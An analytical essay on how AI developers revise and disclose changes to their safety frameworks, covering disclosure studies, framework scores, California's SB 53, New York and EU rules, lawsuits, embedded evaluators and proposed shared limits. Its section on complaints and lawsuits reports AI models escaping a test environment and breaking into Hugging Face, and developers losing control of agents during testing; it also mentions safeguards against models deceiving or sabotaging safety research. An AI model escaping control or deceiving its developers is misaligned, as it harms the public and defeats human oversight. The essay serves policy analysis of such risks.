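Companies disclosed weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict measure, which counts vague mentions as silence, they were silent about 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). If the changes were independent of each other, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. On the lenient measure, which counts only changes that companies left out altogether, the rates were similar, at 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. Companies mentioned another 37% of weakenings only vaguely, compared with 22% of strengthenings.

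I would not put much weight on the strict gap either. Much of it comes from Google DeepMind's version 3.1, in which the company announced eight of ten strengthenings and none of six weakenings. Without that revision, the figures are 69% for strengthenings and 59% for weakenings. Changes described in the same changelog are also not independent, since they all depend on how careful its writer was. Zhu allows for this when comparing lists with prose, but not in the main test of this gap. The gap has some support, because it points the same way in seven of the eight revisions. However, it is only two percentage points in Anthropic's version 3.0, and OpenAI strengthened just two commitments, so there is little to compare.

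### Why companies leave changes out

Zhu considers two explanations from sociology. The first is structural secrecy, which Diane Vaughan used to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In a large organisation, each specialist sees only their own part of the work, and nobody sees how the small departures add up. At an AI company, security staff might rewrite one section of a framework and lawyers another, while the person who writes the changelog lists only the changes they know about. Many changes would go unmentioned without anyone deciding to hide them.

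The other explanation is decoupling, which John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in a 1977 paper. They argued that organisations often keep the formal structure they show outsiders separate from the work they do. A company that values its safety framework partly for how it looks to outsiders would have reason to publicise what it adds and say little about what it loosens.

Structural secrecy could explain why companies leave weakenings undisclosed more often than strengthenings. Zhu argues that it predicts omissions but not this difference, which decoupling does predict. But a new safeguard is usually a project that somebody planned and wants credit for, so the changelog's author is likely to hear about it. A weakening may happen when a lawyer changes "will" to "may", or when an editor cuts a sentence that seemed to repeat another, and the changelog's author may not hear about these edits.

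The lenient result does not show which explanation is right. A company trying to hide a weakened commitment would do better to leave the change out than to draw attention to the subject, so the vague mentions are some evidence against concealment. But a vague mention is easier to defend later than an omission. Only drafts of the changelogs, or interviews with the people who wrote them, could show what those people knew and intended. Zhu therefore defines silence as a feature of the public record and makes no claim about motive.

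### How reliable the figures are

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round of coding. Anthropic's two traced revisions supply 42% of the changes with an account. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Claude models also did all the later checks, including three repeat runs and a blind recoding of disputed entries. No other person coded the data independently, and Zhu also wrote the coding rules and formed the hypothesis.

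Claude showed no obvious bias toward its developer, Anthropic, whose combined strict rate is 62%, compared with 66% for the other companies together. But models from one family may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries, and Zhu compared their answers with the study's using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The agreement scores were at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment. On whether the company had announced the change, the scores were 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about whether an account was clear enough to count as announced rather than partially announced, a distinction that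 affects the strict rate. The strict rates for the sample were still close, at 52% and 55% for the two models and 58% in the study.

The lenient rate looks less reliable than the strict rate. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries and recoded many silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, because it counts silent and partially announced changes the same way.

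Both rates also depend on whether changes are counted by commitment or by section. If a company changes three commitments in one section and announces only one, two-thirds of the changes are silent when counted by commitment. If a section counts as announced when the company announced any change in it, none are silent when counted by section. Zhu recalculated the results by section and got 49% on the strict measure and 20% on the lenient one. The higher figures, counted by commitment, are more useful for someone who relies on a particular promise, such as a customer or a regulator, while the section figures are more useful for someone who only wants to know which parts of a framework to reread.

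A more serious problem is that every material change counts equally. Anthropic explained the end of its pause commitment at length but still has a strict rate of 67%. Another company could announce twenty minor changes, conceal a major one, and score 5%. Without a comparison with other industries, it is also unclear whether 64% is unusually high for documents of this kind.

Finally, the study measures changes in wording, not in practice. A company may delete a promise and still do what it had promised. It may also break a promise without revising it, as OpenAI's researchers said happened with the company's pledge of 20% of its computing power, and a study of revisions would not detect this.

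### How good the frameworks are

A company can disclose every change and still have a poor framework. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of the same twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

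A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and such a company would score 75%. In analysing and evaluating risk, the figures were 17% and 39%.

The argument that AI is too new for firm rules is reasonable for risk analysis, since nobody may yet know how to set a numerical limit on the risk from a model. It is much weaker for governance, because banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and none included a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

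Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, not whether it was well designed, and they took each framework at face value. They note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and test results, although it had committed to share such results. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, possibly because ambitious promises are easier to publish when a company faces less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic came first for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the pause commitment.

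Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence available by 3 June. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The institute also concluded that the first four had weakened or voided pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

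Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers weighted each indicator as they saw fit, so their grades are expert opinions rather than measurements. They also worked partly from SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so the index does not independently confirm Stelling and colleagues' results.

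### Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

The most detailed study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored each company separately, agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

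The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores it describes.)

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail. But for each security question, at least one company met the standard with public evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

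Some of the high marks are also generous. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter test.

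The study cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the study suggests that the first group's business practices may already have fitted the commitments better.

The promise companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 is easier to check because it included publishing a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not done so by November 2025. Stelling and colleagues name the French company Mistral among those without one. When Mistral received a failing grade in the 2026 index, it told Axios that the institute's approach penalised open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. That complaint may be fair,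 but it does not explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen signatories had not met every part of the Seoul promise. By this demanding standard, Meta and xAI fell short along with Mistral, although Meta had published a framework that month and xAI a draft, while Mistral had published nothing.

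The table compares the companies in Zhu's study. Higher figures are better in every column except the silent rate, where lower is better. The silent rates cover only the revisions that Zhu traced, so they exclude the five for which Anthropic published redlines.

| Company | Strict silent rate (Zhu) | Framework quality (Stelling and colleagues) | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) |
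|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 62% | 34% | 80% | B− |
| OpenAI | 57% | 33% | 83% | C+ |
| Google | 63% | 20% | 77% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 67% | C− |
| Microsoft | 86% | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
| Naver | 71% | 10% | Did not sign | Not graded |
| xAI | No account | 16% | Did not sign | D |

Anthropic and OpenAI do best in every column, but all four studies rely mainly on what companies publish, which favours those that publish a lot. It is harder to find out whether a company follows its own framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

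### How to check a new revision

A reader with an afternoon to spare can apply Zhu's method to a single revision.

1. Save the old version, the new version and everything the company published about the change. Look for earlier copies in the Internet Archive as well. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label, although only Meta's replacement altered any commitments materially. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework, so nobody can check its changelog for that document against them.

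2. Compare the two texts before reading the company's explanation, which will otherwise steer you towards the changes it chose to mention. Use the company's redline if there is one, or make one with a word processor. If a commitment has disappeared, search the rest of the framework and the company's other policies in case it has moved.

3. Apply the six tests to each commitment that changed. Write down whether it became stricter, looser or both. Pay attention to small words such as "may", "including" and "for example".

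4. Now read the company's account and mark each material change as announced, partially announced or silent. Work out both rates, and treat them as rough if there are fewer than about thirty changes.

5. Set the rates aside and pick out the few changes that affect when the company must stop, who can overrule a safety decision and which outsiders can check it. Find the reason the company gave for each, and ask whether it justifies that particular change. If the company gave no reason, ask it for one.

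## What has constrained revisions and what has not

A reader who finds a weakened commitment can ask the company why it made the change, but the company does not have to answer. Boards, courts, officials, evaluators and staff have stronger ways to object. So far, most of them have failed to stop a change or have never tried.

| Mechanism | Who can use it | What it can stop | Where someone used it | Result |
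|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Directors | Almost any decision, by dismissing the chief executive | OpenAI, 2023 | Altman returned within five days |
| Mission trust | Trustees | A decision the board supports, by replacing directors | No public use against Anthropic's management | Untested |
| Charity law | State attorneys general | A restructuring that harms a charity's purpose | OpenAI, 2024–2025 | The nonprofit kept control, but the profit cap went |
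| Private lawsuit | Donors or stockholders | A breach of a legal duty | Musk v. OpenAI | Filed too late, so no ruling on the promise |
| Contract | Either party | New terms that one party rejects | Anthropic and the Pentagon | Anthropic kept two limits and lost the business |
| Framework law | California's attorney general | A breach of a published framework | Complaint about OpenAI, February 2026 | No announced penalty |
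| General business law | California's attorney general | Deceptive or dangerous practices | California v. OpenAI, November 2026 | Pending |
| Outside evaluators | Organisations that the company admits | Nothing directly, but they can contradict the company | Anthropic's Risk Reports | METR published its disagreement |
| Staff pressure | Employees | A decision that depends on their work | Google, 2018, and OpenAI, 2023 | Google adopted limits it later dropped, and OpenAI's board gave way |

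Only the attorneys general clearly altered a company's plan before it took effect. They could do so because a charity controlled OpenAI, and because OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not object to a deal on which billions of dollars depended before it closed that deal. A company needs no such assurance from anyone to rewrite its safety framework. Staff have also had influence, and at Google they pushed the company into adopting limits. But OpenAI's employees used theirs to defeat the board that was supposed to oversee the company.

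### California's law on safety frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, safety frameworks have had legal force in California. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each must publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the internal use of models.

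The law does not set the thresholds or require anyone to pause. For instance, a company must describe its approach to outside assessment, but it decides how much assessment to have.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define the term (DLA Piper, 2025). Zhu's definition of a material change applies to each commitment separately, but the law applies to the framework as a whole, so a company could argue that changing one "will" to "may" was not material. The company can also publish its justification after making the change, whereas California's agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission.

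A company can be penalized up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, failing to publish a required document, failing to report a serious incident, or making misleading statements about its compliance. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework. A company that promised to test every model and skipped one has plainly broken its framework, but it is hard to see how a company could break a promise that it "may consider" a pause.

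The state can fine a company that falls short of a strict framework but not one that follows a lax framework, so the law makes a demanding promise riskier to publish than a vague one. The legislature had a reason to leave the content of the frameworks to companies, because detailed thresholds set in 2025 would have gone out of date, as the developers' own tests did within a year or two.

SB 53's rule on honesty may do more to discourage quiet weakening of safety commitments. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A changelog that described the removal of a major safeguard as a clarification might break this rule, though no court appears to have considered the question.

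Many of the promises in earlier sections fall outside California's law, which concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Google could delete its pledge on surveillance today without having to explain the change to the state, and OpenAI's pledge of computing power was never part of a framework. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so it would have done little to help Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

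Both Anthropic and OpenAI have also written separate documents for legal compliance. Zhu found that Anthropic goes beyond the statute in its document by promising a changelog as well as a justification within 30 days. The drawback of separate documents is that a company can keep its most demanding promises in the document regulators are less likely to enforce, as OpenAI does with its promise to halt development of Critical models.

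### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version copies much of the language of California's law and uses the same thresholds for size and revenue. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Private citizens cannot sue under either law.

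A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A signatory must send each update of its framework to the AI Office, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Applies to companies that sign |
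| Regular review | Every year | Every year | At least every twelve months |
| After a change | New text and a justification within 30 days | Updated framework after a material modification | Changelog, and notice to the AI Office within five business days |
| Explicit duty to list every change | No | No | No |

A new oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules on reporting and publication, so it might be able to require a full list of changes without a new statute.

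State laws may not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and in January 2026 the US Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating the task force does not by itself displace any state law. In June two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would also bar states from enforcing laws aimed at AI development for three years. If the bill passed in that form, California could lose its power to make developers justify revisions, and the effect on revisions would depend on whether the federal law replaced that duty.

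### What companies remain free to change

Suppose a developer has promised that it "will" pause if its safeguards are not ready, and now wants to say only that it "may consider" pausing. In California it can publish the new text with a sentence citing competitive conditions as the reason, and no official has to find that reason convincing. In Europe it must also supply a changelog, but the AI Office does not have to approve the change in advance. Once in force, the weaker commitment would be hard to breach. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", honest communication about it and no violations.

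There is a good argument for letting companies revise their frameworks without official approval. Requiring approval for every revision might have delayed useful ones, such as OpenAI's better way of judging safeguards, and would have given companies another reason not to publish ambitious frameworks. A short period of public notice before a weaker rule took effect would interfere much less. Staff and outsiders would have time to object, and the company could still go ahead. Urgent changes would need an exception, but weakening a safeguard is seldom urgent except in response to a competitor.

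Zhu proposes a more modest duty: each developer would list every material change to a commitment and say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers could check against the text. Zhu argues that the present duties require the wrong thing, a justification, which explains why a framework changed but may not identify what changed. Even the EU's changelog could consist of a line such as "we made our safeguards less prescriptive".

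The list would also help auditors, because an auditor who checks a company only against its current framework will treat every unannounced weakening as the normal standard. A marked-up copy of the text would satisfy Zhu's proposal, but Zhu concedes that companies might comply in form only, by marking hundreds of edits without pointing out the few that matter. A list that gives the direction of each change avoids this problem, so regulators should ask for it even when a company publishes a marked-up copy. Making the list would take little extra work, since a company already has to compare the two versions to know what it is approving.

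Companies could still weaken their promises under Zhu's duty, but it would be harder for them to keep getting credit for those promises afterwards.

### Complaints and lawsuits so far

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was OpenAI's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to keep such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and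 had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

The company also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

A company can narrow a promise by explaining what it meant, without issuing a new version that would prompt a changelog or a justification. OpenAI may have been right about what it had intended, but it published the clarification along with the model that depended on it, when it could have amended the framework first. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public finding appears to have followed.

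California's first major action against a developer's safety practices used older laws. On 16 November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because its models had escaped a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state sued under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

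The definitions in SB 53 may help explain the choice. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage counts as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The older laws also offer better remedies, since the attorney general can recover only a fine under SB 53. California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would total only $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted once against both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC. But it also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits from the alleged misconduct.

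Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive. If the court agrees, companies may be liable for promises they make in blog posts and interviews, even if their frameworks don't include them. That liability would deter companies from claiming safeguards they do not have, but it would not deter them from openly withdrawing a promise. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

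Private groups cannot enforce SB 53, so they have had to rely on other laws. Four days before California sued, a coalition of advocacy groups sued to stop five leading companies from developing AI further, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger of AI. The groups are seeking far more than any company ever promised, so even a ruling in their favour might do little to clarify when a company may revise a commitment.

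### Evaluators inside the companies

Laws that require publication help outsiders compare documents, but they don't help them find out what a company does. Under SB 53, a developer must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it may report that none did. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies have to make so little public.

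Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily given some independent evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

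OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in mid-November and covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements improve on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, none of which promised evaluators the freedom to publish without interference. They could also catch failures that comparing texts would miss. If the agreed scope had included computing budgets, an evaluator at OpenAI in 2023 could have discovered within months that the Superalignment team was not getting its promised 20% of compute.

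The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. Bank examiners work for a regulator, which can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only publish what it finds. Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires it to keep METR in that role. Anthropic also used its right to redact some of the findings behind METR's November conclusions. Readers could still learn what METR concluded, which is better than having only the company's word. At OpenAI, a delay could matter as much as a redaction, because a warning about a model is less useful once the model is on sale.

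California began to build a system of outside AI auditors in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register with the state, and may not audit a company if they have an interest that could impair their objectivity. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that developers do not need an audit to do business in the state, though having one can reduce their liability for harm. An executive order that month raised the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside frontier companies, which would be closer to bank supervision.

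An earlier California bill, SB 1047, contained a section on outside audits. Newsom vetoed the bill, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, left the section out of SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener thinks such provisions could return under the next governor.

### What staff can report

Employees often know about a broken promise before anyone else, and SB 53 newly protects some of them. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The protection applies even if the employee is mistaken, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe there was such a danger or violation.

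If the employee sues and shows that their report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A large developer must also have an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused. At OpenAI in 2023, Sutskever warned the board about Altman in a disappearing email. An anonymous channel that reached the directors might have served him better, and might have prompted someone to check his evidence.

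The protection has gaps that matter for revisions. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude a lawyer who redrafts the framework or an engineer who sees that a promised project has no computing resources. Other staff can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. The larger gap is that lawfully weakening a framework is not a violation, so an employee who learns that the company plans to drop its pause commitment next month has no clear protection for reporting it unless the change itself creates a specific and substantial danger. These provisions also do not protect disclosures to journalists or the public.

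Keeping some reports confidential makes sense because details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker, but a draft policy rarely poses that risk. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received, which should give some idea of whether staff use the protections.

Staff have also tried to influence governments. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Unlike the Google employees who wanted their company to give up one contract in 2018, they were asking for something no single employer could provide. That makes sense if the main obstacle to slowing down is competition from other companies. But staff have less leverage over a government than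 over their employer, because a threat to resign puts less pressure on it.

### Proposals for shared limits

Company leaders have since made their own proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei's November essay, outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside leading developers, and, unlike SB 53, let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

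On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise those limits over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The proposal resembles an if-then commitment that every company would share.

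OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words or word fragments, in which the model gave the one that actually came next a probability of pᵢ, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means a better model. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that developers can calculate before a model has done anything dangerous.

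Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous. This is a serious objection to using perplexity as the measure, but a much weaker objection to shared limits.

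David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. OpenAI had faced a similar charge in August, when it asked California to add monitoring and security requirements to SB 53. A year earlier, it had lobbied against that law, arguing that small companies could not absorb the costs as easily as large ones. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the new requirements could create a "moat" around established developers if they eventually applied to more companies. He also thought such protections might be necessary, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

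The charge is plausible, but whether it holds depends on which companies a rule covers. SB 53's revenue threshold spares small companies, and a waiting period for much stronger models would mostly delay the leading developers. A requirement for large compliance teams would be a better reason for suspicion, especially if it applied to start-ups. A rule can also be needed even if it helps the company that proposed it.

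President Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown and preferred a voluntary approach. In September, Brockman, Musk, Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed a statement of principles with him, committing their companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Voluntary safety frameworks were already supposed to provide such controls.

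### Would shared rules restore the old promises?

The hypothetical company Alder would pause if its rival did and break its promise if the rival did not. In practice it would have to guess. Let p be the probability, as Alder sees it, that the rival will pause. Pausing costs Alder $1.0 billion if the rival pauses too and $5.8 billion if it does not, so the expected cost in billions is

1.0p + 5.8(1 − p) = 5.8 − 4.8p.

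Breaking the promise costs Alder $3 billion, so it keeps its word if 5.8 − 4.8p is less than 3. This requires p, its confidence in its rival, to be above about 0.58.

A voluntary statement of principles may not raise p much, because the rival is making the same calculation about Alder. Evaluators inside both companies could help by giving each company better evidence of what the other was doing, and so could a law that treats both alike. The alternative is to make breaking the promise more expensive, but SB 53's fines are far too small to change Alder's decision. A power to block training, as in Amodei's proposal, would not depend on setting the right fine.

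Shared rules would address the main reason Anthropic gave for ending its pause commitment, at least for the developers they covered. They would also strengthen Anthropic's remaining duty to delay when it has strong evidence that all its rivals are better protected. Such evidence would be very hard to get at present, but inspections of every leading developer could supply it.

But American law would not bind developers in China, and a company could cite competition from them as it now cites competition from its American rivals. The employees who wrote in July were right to ask for an international effort, though it would be much harder to arrange than a federal law. Shared rules would also not clarify ambiguous thresholds, as the dispute over perplexity shows, and they would not stop companies from dropping promises for other reasons, as OpenAI did with its cap on investors' profits.

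A company that says it dropped a promise only because its rivals would not match it should support rules that bind them all, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do. That counts in their favour, but a company gives up little by supporting a law that is not close to passing. Committing now to restore specific promises once such a law took effect would be better evidence of their sincerity.

Governments also revise their commitments. New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum fines by 90% before the law took effect. The original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But legislators had to pass that change in a public vote, and a company can weaken its own framework without one.
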